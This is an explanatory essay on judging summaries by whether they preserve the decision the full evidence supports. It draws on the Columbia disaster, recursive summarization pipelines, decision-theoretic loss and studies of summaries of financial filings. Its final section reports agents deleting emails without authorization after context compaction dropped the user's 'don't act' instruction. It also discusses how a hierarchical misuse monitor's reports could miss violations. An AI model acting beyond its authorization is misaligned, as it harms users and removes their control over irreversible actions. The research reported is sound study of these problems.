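# Decision relevance as the criterion for what a summary must retain

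## Summaries that feed a verdict

Regulators and managers often have more evidence than one person can read, so they rely on summaries written by others. In a large organisation, these summaries may be shortened again before they reach the person deciding. Language models now do much of this summarising, and sometimes another model makes the decision. Decision relevance is one criterion for judging such summaries. A summary meets it to the extent that the verdict someone reaches from it is as good as the one the full evidence would support. A summary can be readable and accurate in every sentence but still do badly by this criterion.

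About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched in 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the leading edge of the left wing, breaching the heat shielding. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas came in through the breach and melted the wing's structure from inside, and all seven astronauts died. NASA had known about the strike since the day after launch. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers from the agency and its contractors, had spent about a week estimating the damage.

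Their estimate was based partly on Crater, a mathematical tool for predicting how deep debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted the prediction, partly because they regarded Crater as conservative, meaning that it tended to predict more damage than occurred. They argued this on a slide titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The last line of the same slide listed the volume of the foam ramp as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the test piece.

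On that estimate, the foam was 640 times larger than the objects in the data behind the model (later analysis put the figure at 400). The tests that made Crater look conservative used much smaller objects, so they gave little support to the slide's reassuring title. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information whose analysis of the slide appears in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), suggested that a better headline would have called the models irrelevant.

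The decisive number was on the slide, at the bottom of six levels of headings and bullet points, but it dropped out at the next stage. At 7 a.m. on 24 January the team briefed Don McCormack, the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, for 40 minutes and stressed how much they did not know. An hour later McCormack gave a three-minute oral version, without the slides, to the Mission Management Team, the managers with operational control over the flight. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it had hit, and named Crater as the official evaluation tool, but in the transcript he never mentions how far the foam was outside Crater's test data. The official minutes of that meeting left out the debris strike.

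The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that information generally gets "rolled-up" as it moves up a hierarchy, and weak signals drop out of memos and formal presentations. Key explanations get filtered out between analysts and leaders, so a senior manager could read the engineers' slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life.

The slide alone does not explain the accident. The engineers concluded that their limited analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue. Managers had also decided two days before the briefing not to pursue images of the wing in orbit, and the Board put much of the blame on NASA's safety culture. The engineers still wanted those images and discussed adding a slide to ask for them, but dropped the idea. Getting images of the wing was the useful step managers could still have taken on 24 January, and the strongest reasons for taking it were the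 ones partly lost as the analysis was passed up to them.

### How a recursive summary works

A recursive summarization pipeline has, by design, much the same shape as NASA's chain of briefings, which grew out of meetings and habit. A program cuts the *source*, the full body of evidence, into *chunks*, each small enough for one summarizer to read. At the lowest layer, a summarizer called a *leaf* reads one chunk and writes a short summary. The program joins several neighbouring summaries into a new text and gives that to another summarizer, which shortens it again. This repeats, layer by layer, until a single text remains. At the top, or *root*, a *reader* (a person or a model) takes this last summary and gives the *verdict*, the decision or answer the pipeline exists to produce.

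Only the summarizers at the leaves read the original wording, and each reads only a small piece of it. The reader gets a summary of the whole, but only after other people or models have chosen what to keep over several rounds.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known early example, built at OpenAI. It used versions of GPT-3, a language model that could read only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), while the books in the training set averaged over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarized each piece in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and had the model summarize each group, which gave about 20 summaries at the second layer. It repeated this until one summary remained, usually after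 two further layers. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. In total, roughly 120,000 tokens of book became a summary of at most 384 tokens, or about one token in 300.

The researchers also gave the model as many earlier summaries from the same layer as would fit, to indicate roughly where in the story the passage fell. The leaf summary of page 50 could therefore draw on summaries of some earlier pages, but not on anything later.

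The researchers wanted to find out how people can supervise a model on a task too long for them to check. Reading one of the books took a person over 12 hours, but judging a single step of the pipeline took minutes, so they paid people to write and compare summaries one step at a time, and trained the model on those judgments. The paper acknowledges a drawback of this method. The people judging a step compared the summary only with the text directly beneath it. Above the first layer, that text was itself a summary, so if a first-layer summary had left something out, the people judging the next layer had no way to notice.

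Errors therefore built up. Wu and colleagues asked people who had read the whole book to rate the final summaries from 1 to 7, and these ratings were significantly lower than those for any individual step. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, a score that human-written summaries sometimes got too, but on average the model remained well below human writers. Some mistakes occurred because each leaf summary was based on a short passage without its context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The leaf summary, based only on the passage, described a marriage proposal. Omissions are harder to spot, since the passage doesn't show that a minor detail will matter two hundred pages later, and any detail left out of a leaf summary is unavailable to every layer above.

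The researchers also gave the summaries to a separate question-answering model and tested it on questions about books and film scripts. The model scored 21.0 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers when it used the summaries from one layer below the top, joined end to end, and 18.5 when it used only the final summary. The lower-layer text was also longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the last round of summarizing, but it does show that this round removed material that could have helped answer questions.

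OpenAI's pipeline stopped at the summary, but some of its successors also produce a verdict. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (February 2025), describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, watches for misuse of the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. The system has two layers. The first condenses a single interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The second takes hundreds of these summaries, typically all from one user, and produces a report on what that user seems to be doing, with a classification of how harmful it looks. Human reviewers start from that report, and the process can end in a warning or a ban. The second layer is needed because some misuse shows only across many requests. For example, a single request to click a button on a website could come from somebody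 testing the site or from a fraudulent click farm.

Drug regulators have also begun to use summarizing models. According to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration introduced a language model named Elsa across the agency in June 2025. The uses the FDA lists include summarizing adverse events (reports of harm in people who took a drug) to support safety assessments. Such a tool does not necessarily work in layers, but its summaries go to people who judge whether drugs are safe.

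### Judging the text, or judging the decision

Researchers have mostly graded summaries by comparing them with other texts. Measures of word overlap, most commonly ROUGE, count the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Salience is whether the summary keeps the facts readers consider most important, and factual consistency is whether the source supports every statement in it. *Textual loss* is what a summary loses by standards like these.

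Wu and colleagues used all of these in some form. They reported ROUGE scores and told the people judging summaries to look for accuracy and coverage. Coverage meant that a summary should contain only important information and omit nothing more important than what it included. That instruction works tolerably well for a novel, because most readers roughly agree on what matters in a plot. It is much less clear for evidence, since an item can be important to one question and irrelevant to another. In his three minutes, McCormack told the meeting that there could be significant tile damage. That was the right thing to tell a manager who wanted to know whether tile repairs might delay the shuttle's next flight, but it was a poor basis for deciding whether to look at the wing before bringing seven people home.

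The rival criterion is how well a summary preserves the decision that the original supports. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply it to financial documents and call it "information fidelity." They are concerned with summaries that keep the headline results of a company's filing but drop the caveats or offsetting facts needed to interpret them. Every remaining sentence may be true, yet an investor may come away optimistic when the full filing would have made them cautious. A check for factual consistency will pass such a summary because it tests only the sentences that are there.

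In practice, people often check a summary's text even when its purpose is plainly to inform a decision. At Anthropic, Sumers and colleagues had staff compare summaries of single interactions with the originals. The staff found 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for judging harm, a standard that already takes the decision partly into account. For the reports on whole users, the team went further and compared the model's harm classifications with human reviewers' conclusions. But those reviewers began by reading the same reports, and they opened the underlying interactions when a report seemed to point to a violation, so this procedure would probably have missed any violation that a report left out.

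Textual criteria are easy to apply, and they need no agreement about what the summary is for, which suits a text that many people will read for different reasons. Applying decision relevance requires naming the decision and having some idea of the verdict the full source would support. But people usually summarize a source because nobody can read all of it. This seems to me the most serious practical difficulty with the criterion, and it calls for indirect tests, since the verdicts from the summary and the full source often can't be compared directly.

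The formal measure, *decision loss*, compares the best decision available from the summary with the best decision available from the source, because a particular reader might decide badly from either. Columbia's managers, for example, might have read every page of the engineers' work and still declined to seek images. A summary that led them to the same refusal would have preserved their decision, even though the decision was bad.

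### A drug approval with fixed numbers

In a hypothetical case, a regulator must approve or reject a new drug that is either safe or seriously harmful, with a 5% chance that it is harmful. The 5% is the regulator's uncertainty about the drug as a whole, not the share of patients who would be harmed. Approving a safe drug is worth 100, in whatever units the regulator uses for public benefit, approving a harmful one is worth −900, and rejecting the drug is worth 0 in either case.

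| | Drug is safe (95%) | Drug is harmful (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 100 | −900 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of approving is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 95 − 45 = 50

Since 50 is more than the 0 from rejecting, the regulator should approve. If *p* is the chance of harm, approving is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 900 × *p*, or 100 − 1,000 × *p*. This is positive when *p* is below 10%. At exactly 10% the two options are equally good, and above it the regulator should reject. The threshold is this low because a wrong approval loses nine times as much as a right one gains.

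Suppose the evidence on the drug is too long for the regulator to read, so a pipeline summarizes it. The source consists of trial reports and case records, each leaf reads a chunk of it, and the regulator approves or rejects the drug at the root. Whether an item belongs in the final summary depends on whether it leaves the chance of harm above or below 10%. Many readers would call a finding that raises the chance from 5% to 8% important, but taken alone it doesn't change the verdict, because approving is still worth 20. A finding that raises the chance from 5% to 12% changes the verdict to rejection, because approving is then worth −20. A finding that lowers the chance below 5%, taken alone, can't change the verdict, because the regulator was already going to approve.

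A leaf or a later layer might summarize the safety evidence as "the drug is very probably safe". That sentence is true whether the chance of harm is 5% or 12%, so a check for factual consistency would pass it in both cases. But the regulator should approve the drug at 5% and reject it at 12%, and cannot tell from the sentence which case applies.

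## Decision loss and the value of information

If a pipeline writes "the drug is very probably safe" for every file it receives, the regulator will approve every drug, which is the right decision for most of them. Decision loss measures the harm from writing the same summary every time. It combines in one number how often a file supported rejection and how much the regulator loses by approving the drug in those cases.

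The calculation is simplest with losses instead of payoffs. The loss from an action is the difference between its payoff and that of the best action for someone who knew the truth. Rejecting a safe drug loses 100, approving a harmful one loses 900, and the correct decision in either case loses nothing. With a 5% chance of harm, approving has an expected loss of 0.05 × 900 = 45, and rejecting has an expected loss of 0.95 × 100 = 95. The regulator should approve, as before, and 45 is the lowest expected loss possible without further evidence.

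For a reader who decides from any text M, the least attainable expected loss is

R(M) = min over π of E[ℓ(Y, π(M))]

Here Y is the truth that determines how well an action turns out, such as whether the drug is harmful. The letter π stands for a decision rule, which names an action for each text the reader might receive, so π(M) is the action the reader takes after reading M. The loss from that action is ℓ(Y, π(M)). E is the average over everything that might be the case, weighted by probability, and "min" picks the rule that makes this average smallest. If X is the source and M the summary, the decision loss is

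D(M) = R(M) − R(X)

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, use this measure for models that carry notes from one task to the next. In their version, the action can also depend on the question asked later and on anything else the reader knows. The formula above omits both because they don't change in the drug case.

Decision loss is an average over all the sources that might have come in, so it describes a way of summarizing, not a single summary. A pipeline that always writes "very probably safe" has a positive decision loss even if today's file happened to support approval.

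Decision loss can't be negative for a reader with unlimited time, because that reader could write the summary from the source and decide from that. Real readers may lack the time or ability to do this. Taking the minimum over every possible rule therefore measures the information in the text, while taking it only over rules that a particular kind of reader could follow measures the information that reader could use.

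### What a signal is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain in decision quality from knowing an item before deciding. In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard calculated it by subtracting the expected profit without the information from the expected profit with it. The paper is reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

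His example was a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of dollars, say), and the lowest rival bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. A bid of b wins with probability 1 − b/2 and then earns b − 1/2 on average. The best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28.

Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one of the two unknown numbers. Learning its own cost lets the company adjust its bid, which raises the expected profit by only 1/96. Learning the lowest rival bid raises the expected profit by 27/96, doubling it. The second number is worth 27 times as much as the first, though its range is only twice as wide. A company that knows the lowest rival bid can win by bidding just below it, or stay out if that price is too low. Knowing its own cost helps it much less in choosing a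 bid. Howard concluded that the company should not hire cost accountants to reduce its uncertainty about cost unless they charged considerably less than 1/96.

The same subtraction works for the drug. Suppose the source may contain a strong signal of harm, such as a pattern of liver injuries, which appears for 80% of harmful drugs and 10% of safe ones. Before anybody looks, the chance of finding it is

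0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.04 + 0.095 = 0.135

Harmful drugs account for 0.04 of that 0.135, so if the signal appears, the chance of harm rises from 5% to about 30%. This is above the 10% threshold, so the regulator should reject the drug. If the signal doesn't appear, the chance of harm falls to about 1.2%, and the regulator should approve it. Rejected drugs add 0 to the expected value of deciding this way, and approved drugs add 0.855 × 100 − 0.01 × 900 = 76.5. The expected value without the signal was 50, so the signal is worth 26.5.

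A weak signal, such as a slight excess of headaches, might appear for 30% of harmful drugs and 20% of safe ones.

| | Strong signal | Weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm if it appears | 29.6% | 7.3% |
| Chance of harm if it doesn't | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Verdict if it appears | Reject | Approve |
| Verdict if it doesn't | Approve | Approve |
| Expected value with the signal | 76.5 | 50 |
| Value of information | 26.5 | 0 |

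The weak signal is informative about the drug, since the chance of harm is nearly 50% higher when it appears. But the regulator approves the drug either way, so the signal has zero value on its own, though two such signals together can have value.

An item can even be very informative and still have no value for a decision. Suppose every harmful drug fails a laboratory test, along with half of the safe ones. Nearly half of all drugs would pass, which would prove them safe. A failure would raise the chance of harm to 9.5%, which is still below the threshold, so the test would not change any approval decision. A researcher would want the result in any account of the drug's safety, but a summary written only for the approval decision could leave it out.

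When a summary drops an item but keeps everything else relevant to the verdict, its decision loss equals the item's value of information. A pipeline that drops the strong signal therefore lowers the regulator's expected value by 26.5 per drug. With Howard's clairvoyant, the regulator would know for certain which drugs were harmful and have an expected value of 95, so no evidence about harm can be worth more than 45.

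These values assume that the reader learns whether the signal is present. A leaf that mentions liver injuries only when it finds them can still pass on the full value if the reader knows that it checked for them. Otherwise, the reader can't tell whether a leaf that doesn't mention injuries found none or left them out.

### When two sources can share a summary

Many different sources can lead to the same short summary, and the reader has to treat them all alike. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) gives an exact rule for which sources can safely share a summary when the summarizer knows the question. The paper is about the memory of language agents, so its sources are histories of past conversations.

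For a fixed question, let Δ(h, a) be the amount by which action a falls short of the best action for someone who has read the whole history h. A group of histories can share one summary, with a loss of at most ε for each history, exactly when some single action a has Δ(h, a) ≤ ε for every history h in the group. This is because a reader who gets the same summary for every history takes the same action for all of them, so that action must be within ε of the best one for each history.

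In the drug example, the rule lets a file that puts the chance of harm at 2% share a summary with one that puts it at 8% without any loss, because the regulator should approve both drugs. Files at 8% and 12% are closer together, but they can share a summary only if the regulator will tolerate a loss of 20. Approving both drugs loses 20 on the second, and rejecting both loses 20 on the first.

Checking histories two at a time doesn't show whether a larger group can share one summary. Suppose three patients are each allergic to a different one of three antibiotics. For any two patients, one antibiotic suits both, but none suits all three. The summary "allergic to one antibiotic" would be true of every patient but wouldn't tell a doctor which antibiotic to prescribe. This problem can't arise when there are only two possible verdicts, such as approve and reject. Finding the best way to sort histories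 into a fixed number of groups is also NP-complete, even if the value of every action in every history is known. No known method solves every large case quickly, so practical systems have to approximate.

The rule limits the worst-case loss, whereas decision loss is an average, so the two can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a pipeline drops the strong signal, so a regulator can't tell which files contained it. Approving every drug loses about 196 for each file with the signal, and rejecting every drug loses about 88 for each file without it. A regulator who wants to limit the worst loss would reject every drug. But only 13.5% of files contain the signal, so approving loses 26.5 on average and rejecting loses 76.5. A regulator who wants to minimize the average loss would approve every drug, knowing that the rare mistakes will be large.

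A working summarizer can't calculate any of this, because it doesn't know the right answer when it decides what to keep. In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of methods for compressing what language models remember, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) argue that existing importance scores are all stand-ins for the loss from dropping an item. Some methods keep the words the model attends to most, others keep the words that are hardest to predict, and others ask a model which facts seem important.

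Similarity of wording or topic is another common stand-in. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* tests it on LoCoMo, a set of questions about very long conversations. The researchers sampled 1,000 pairs of questions and measured the similarity of the relevant passages using numerical representations of their meaning. For each pair, they joined the passages needed for the two answers, cut the result to a fixed length, and checked whether a model could still answer both questions from it. The rank correlation between similarity and success was 0.103, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Similarity scored 0.548 at distinguishing pairs in which the model could answer both questions from pairs in which it could not; guessing would score 0.5.

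This is strong evidence that similarity is a poor guide to what can share a limited space, but it isn't a direct test of the merging rule. The rule concerns whether one action suits several histories for the same question, while the experiment tested whether the evidence for two different questions fits into one short text. The result also depends partly on where the researchers cut that text.

The paper also describes DeMem, a memory system that approximates the rule. It has a fixed number of memory slots and sends each combination of history and question to one of them. It splits a slot only when the scores of its past answers show, with high confidence, that two cases in the slot can't share a near-best action. When all methods could show the answering model the same amount of text, DeMem supplied 83% of the passages that annotators had marked as necessary. Retrieval by similarity supplied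 66%, and an ideal selection would have supplied 89%.

With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, DeMem got 91.1% of the LoCoMo questions right, compared with 88.8% for the best rival, Mnemis, and 68.1% for the model reading the whole conversation. DeMem's lead over Mnemis was smaller than the variation between runs, which was about four percentage points for each system. DeMem also had the advantage of learning from scores that a separate model gave its answers, while the rivals in the main comparison followed fixed procedures. When the researchers reversed 20% of those scores at random, DeMem's accuracy fell to 88.9%, about the same as Mnemis's. In a separate comparison using a smaller model, DeMem answered 49.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.6% and 45.0% for two systems that also learn from results.

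A narrower experiment tests the principle more directly by replacing only the step that selects evidence in two existing systems, leaving the stored text and the answering model unchanged. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 72.5% in one and from 73.7% to 79.9% in the other. Selecting evidence by its effect on the answer therefore seems to help even without the rest of DeMem. However, DeMem missed 37% of the real conflicts in an annotated sample, leaving cases with incompatible evidence in the same slot.

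### What a summary retains and what a reader makes of it

A wrong verdict can come from a poor summary or from a reader who misuses a good one. The DeMem paper estimates the two separately on an annotated part of LoCoMo. It attributes a loss of 3.5 percentage points to having too few slots, 4.7 to choosing the wrong slot, and 2.4 to turning the right slot into an answer. The total of 10.6 points is an upper limit, and the observed error was 8.6.

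Lin and colleagues separate the two exactly in an invented example with three linked projects. Quince's work is finished or unfinished, Rue's audit receipt is valid or invalid, and the four combinations are equally likely. The third project, Verbena, can go ahead only if Quince is finished and Rue's receipt is valid. An agent must report the status of all three. A mistake about Quince or Rue carries a loss of 1/4, and a mistake about Verbena carries a loss of 1/2.

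An agent with no history can only guess. It will be wrong about Quince and Rue half the time each, and about Verbena a quarter of the time if it always holds Verbena back. Its expected loss is 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/8. An agent with the full history makes no mistakes, so the history is worth 3/8.

Suppose the agent's notes record whether Quince is finished but omit Rue's receipt. The best possible reader gets Quince right every time, but is still wrong about Rue half the time and about Verbena a quarter of the time. Its expected loss is 1/4. The notes reduce expected loss from 3/8 to 1/4, so they *retain* a value of 1/8, and their decision loss is 1/4.

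Lin and colleagues then give the same notes to a less capable reader. It applies the rules correctly when it has the facts about both projects, but if either fact is missing, it assumes that nothing is finished, valid or ready to go ahead. Its expected loss is 3/8, the same as with no notes, so the value it *realizes* from them is 0.

| What the agent has | Least attainable loss | Value retained | Value this reader realizes |
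|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes on Quince only | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Full history | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

A better reader than this one would gain 1/8 from the same notes. Somebody who tested only this reader would wrongly conclude that the notes were worthless and might tell the writer to start again. No reader could gain the remaining 1/4, because the notes leave out the fact about Rue.

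It can also be impossible to say how much of an improvement is due to the summary and how much to the reader. In another of their examples, the notes lack the answer to a yes-or-no question and the reader couldn't use it anyway, so the error rate is 1/2. Adding the answer to the notes doesn't lower the error rate unless the reader is also made capable of using it. Making both changes cuts the rate to 0, so whichever comes second appears to deserve all the credit.

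Experiments with real models measure realized value, and the result depends on details unrelated to the summary. Lin and colleagues compared how well DeepSeek Flash, a language model, answered the LoCoMo questions from the complete conversation and from a few retrieved excerpts. The model scored 0.090 lower with the complete conversation than with the excerpts under one set of instructions, but 0.011 higher under another set that asked for short answers, even though the evidence was the same. The scoring rule may explain part of the change, because it recognized only certain ways of saying that information was unavailable.

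Nobody can test every possible reader, so researchers can usually only put bounds on what a summary retains. Lin and colleagues suggest trying several readers on the same summary and taking the lowest loss as an upper bound on the least attainable loss. For a lower bound, they suggest looking for sources that lead to the same summary but require different answers, such as the drug files at 5% and 12% that both become "very probably safe".

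### When the numbers are uncertain

An objection is that this approach depends on numbers nobody has. The 5% chance of harm and the loss of 900 are invented, and a real regulator may refuse to estimate either. If two experts disagree about these numbers, they will also disagree about what the summary should contain.

A summary still depends on these numbers when they are unstated. Dropping the headaches from a leaf and keeping the liver injuries requires a judgment about which of them could matter, and nobody can check the reasons for it. It is more useful to try a range of numbers and report where the verdict changes. In the drug case, a signal has value when its presence would lead to rejection and its absence to approval. The table varies one number at a time to show when that holds.

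| | Prior chance of harm, if approving a harmful drug loses 900 | Loss from approving a harmful drug, if the prior chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signal has value | 1.4% to 33% | 238 to 8,550 |
| Weak signal has value | 6.9% to 11.3% | 1,267 to 2,171 |

The strong signal matters under almost any assumptions a regulator might make. The case for dropping the weak signal is much less robust, because that signal would have some value if the prior chance of harm were 7% instead of 5%. If experts put that chance between 3% and 8%, the strong signal is worth about 12 to 48 and the weak one 0 to about 3. A summary with room for only one signal should keep the strong one, and a summary with more room should include both.

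Some signals can be compared without calculating their value for a particular decision. Suppose a regulator knows only whether the strong signal is present, and spins a wheel that comes up "yes" 33% of the time if the signal is present and 19% of the time if it is absent. The wheel will come up "yes" for 30% of harmful drugs and 20% of safe ones, the same rates as the weak signal. Anybody who has the strong signal can therefore do at least as well as somebody who has only the weak one in every decision that depends on whether the drug is harmful. Lin and colleagues trace this kind of argument to the statistician David Blackwell's work in 1951 and extend it to cases where looking things up has a cost.

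The argument fails when two items are about different things. If one note records the drug's effect on the liver and another its effect on the heart, neither can replace the other, and their ranking depends on the decision and sometimes on which question comes up later. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the value of each note across the whole range of assumptions in such cases. Picking a single best note also requires choosing a rule, such as judging by the worst case or by a weighted average.

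The range also needs limits, because any signal that shifts the chance of harm, however slightly, would change the verdict for some choice of losses. A summarizer that allowed for every conceivable regulator would have to keep every such signal. Someone responsible for the decision has to say which assumptions are plausible, which is easier than choosing exact numbers. A regulator who can't say whether the loss from approving a harmful drug is 900 or 1,100 may still be sure that it is less than 1,267. With a 5% prior, that is enough to justify leaving out the weak signal when it is taken alone.

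## How often accurate summaries change the decision

Researchers who test summaries of real documents rarely have the agreed probabilities and losses needed to calculate decision loss, but they can check whether the same reader reaches the same verdict from the summary as from the source. A change of verdict is a *flip*, and the flip rate is the share of documents with a flip. The TIPSTER SUMMAC evaluation of 1998 was an early example of judging summaries by the decisions they support.

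Some verdicts would change even without a summary. A person who reads a long report twice may judge it differently the second time, and so may a language model, because its answers are partly random. Researchers can measure this by having the reader judge the full source again and counting how often the verdict changes. This rate is the *rereading floor*. If a regulator changed its mind on 7% of drug files after rereading them in full, and on 30% after reading summaries, the summaries would account for roughly 23 percentage points.

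The flip rate doesn't measure how much is lost when verdicts flip. In the drug case, dropping the strong signal flips an ideal regulator's verdict on 13.5% of files, with a decision loss of 26.5 per drug. Another pipeline might flip the verdict on 30% of files, each indicating an 11% chance of harm. Approving those drugs loses only 10 each, so the decision loss averaged over all files is only 3 per drug, even though this pipeline flips more than twice as many verdicts.

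A summary can also change a reader's confidence without changing the verdict. Total variation distance measures this as half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's probability. Suppose a reader of the full report gives a share price a 60% chance of rising, a 30% chance of staying about the same and a 10% chance of falling. If a summary changes these to 50%, 40% and 10%, the distance is 0.10, though the reader still considers a rise most likely.

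### Company filings and earnings calls

Lee and colleagues measured flips on disclosures from the S&P 100, a group of large US companies, for the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. The disclosures were management's discussion of results from 300 quarterly filings and transcripts of 297 earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer questions. Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, each used only the given text to estimate the chances that the company's shares would lose more than 5% in the next quarter, gain more than 5%, or end up in between. The researchers averaged three readings of each text and took the most likely outcome as the verdict.

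Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote the ordinary summaries. Its instructions were to list the 20 most material facts as bullet points, which reduced the documents to 4–5% of their length. The readers' verdicts flipped on 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls when they read these summaries, compared with 7.0% and 5.7% when they reread the full documents.

Lee and colleagues report the floor next to the flip rates but don't subtract it. Subtracting it gives a net increase in flips of 24.5 percentage points for filings and 19.2 for calls, though it doesn't show which documents flipped because of the summary. The floor for filings differed considerably between the two readers. But the ordinary summaries flipped 33.0% of one reader's verdicts on filings and 29.9% of the other's, so an unusually erratic reader can't explain the result.

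Longer summaries helped less than one might expect. The researchers varied the length limit from 5 to 40 bullet points on 150 documents, with Gemini as the only reader. Gemini's probabilities moved less when the summaries were longer, but even at 40 points its verdicts flipped at a rate well above the floor.

The verdict also depended on which model wrote the summary. Lee and colleagues had four models summarize the same documents, and summaries from any two of them led to the same verdict only about 75% of the time on average. Some models tended to make the readers more pessimistic about a company and others more optimistic. An investor who always uses the same summarizer would have no way to notice its slant.

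In one variant, GPT-5.4-mini summarized each chunk of a document separately and a program joined the results, as at the lowest layer of a recursive pipeline. Flips on earnings calls rose to 29.8%, from 24.9% when the model read the whole transcript at once. On filings, the average hardly changed, but only because chunking made one reader's verdicts less faithful and the other's more faithful. The experiment tested only one layer, so it doesn't show how flips would build up if further layers shortened the text again.

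### Facts that qualify other facts

To find out what the summaries had lost, the researchers used a language model to split the filings and transcripts into single facts and sort them into three kinds. Headline facts carry the main news for investors, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts affect how a reader should interpret a headline, such as the fact that the revenue came from a one-off sale. The rest is boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. The earnings calls were shorter, and their summaries lost much less context.

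A summary of a drug file could easily lose information in the same way. A leaf might report that several patients had liver injuries but leave out that they were all taking another medicine known to damage the liver. The regulator might then reject a drug that the full file would support approving.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the missing context had caused the flips. They added context facts that the summarizer had left out to the summaries that had flipped a verdict, then had the reader judge again. This restored the original verdict for 37% of the flipped filings. Some verdicts might have changed back with any extra text, so they also tried adding the same number of boilerplate facts or randomly chosen facts from the same filing. These additions restored the original verdict for 16–19%.

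The difference suggests that missing context caused roughly a fifth of the flips on filings. The evidence is weaker for calls, where context restored 33% of verdicts and the placebos restored 19–27%. Most flips remained with the context added back, so there must be other causes. The test also adds facts in a batch, so it can't show which of them changed the verdict. A leave-one-out test, which removes a single item and asks for the verdict again, isolates the effect of each fact more precisely.

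### Asking for context and comparing summaries

The researchers then told GPT-5.4-mini to keep the comparisons, caveats and offsetting facts needed to interpret each point. Flips on filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, and the drop was too large to attribute to chance for both readers. Flips on calls fell from 24.9% to 22.1%, which could easily be chance.

Some of the improvement on filings may have come from telling the summarizer what the summary was for, rather than from asking it for context. The new instructions did both, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. They mentioned that a reader would judge from the bullet points alone whether the outlook was negative, neutral or positive, whereas the ordinary instructions didn't mention a decision.

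Lee and colleagues also tested an audit that chose between two summaries. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each summarized the document under the new instructions. A third system looked for claims on which the summaries disagreed, searched the source for the relevant passages, and chose the summary that overstated the evidence less. If both overstated it about equally, the system chose the one that covered more of the relevant passages. It could not edit the chosen summary, because in early trials its edits tended to remove context and make the verdicts less faithful.

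On one earnings call, executives from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin discussed possible work on Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system, but warned that they couldn't yet put a figure on the opportunity. One summary listed the work as a main source of new growth and left out the warning. That summary would have led the reader to a positive verdict. The other kept the warning, along with management's admission that older programmes might still cause problems. The auditing system chose the second summary, which led the reader to the same neutral verdict as the full transcript.

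| What the reader judged | Flips on filings | Flips on earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full source, reread | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two models' ordinary summaries, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary with context requested | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Audited choice between two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Auditing had the lowest average flip rate for both kinds of document, but its advantage over asking for context was within the range of chance. Picking one of the same two summaries at random is a fairer baseline for the audit. Compared with that baseline, auditing reduced flips by 2.0 percentage points on filings, which could be chance, and by 3.7 points on calls, which was just outside the range of chance. Most of the improvement on filings therefore came before the audit. Audited summaries still flipped about three times as many verdicts as rereading did.

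### Rules that disappear between agents

Summaries also lose instructions. Agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, often pass work to each other in short notes. When an agent's conversation grows too long for the model to process, the agent also has to summarize it and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue but didn't authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where it hadn't. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the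 first message after compaction, with the same summaries and inboxes, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is good evidence that losing the instruction caused many of the deletions.

How often instructions survive varies greatly with the setting. In a larger test by the same researchers, summaries kept only 17% of instructions on average. But those instructions had been inserted into very long conversations, many of them assembled from unrelated ones, and most of the summaries were written by smaller models. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of 269 user instructions survived the next compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, compared with 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle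 and colleagues suggest that models keep the information required to continue the task, and that the task can continue without the restrictions.

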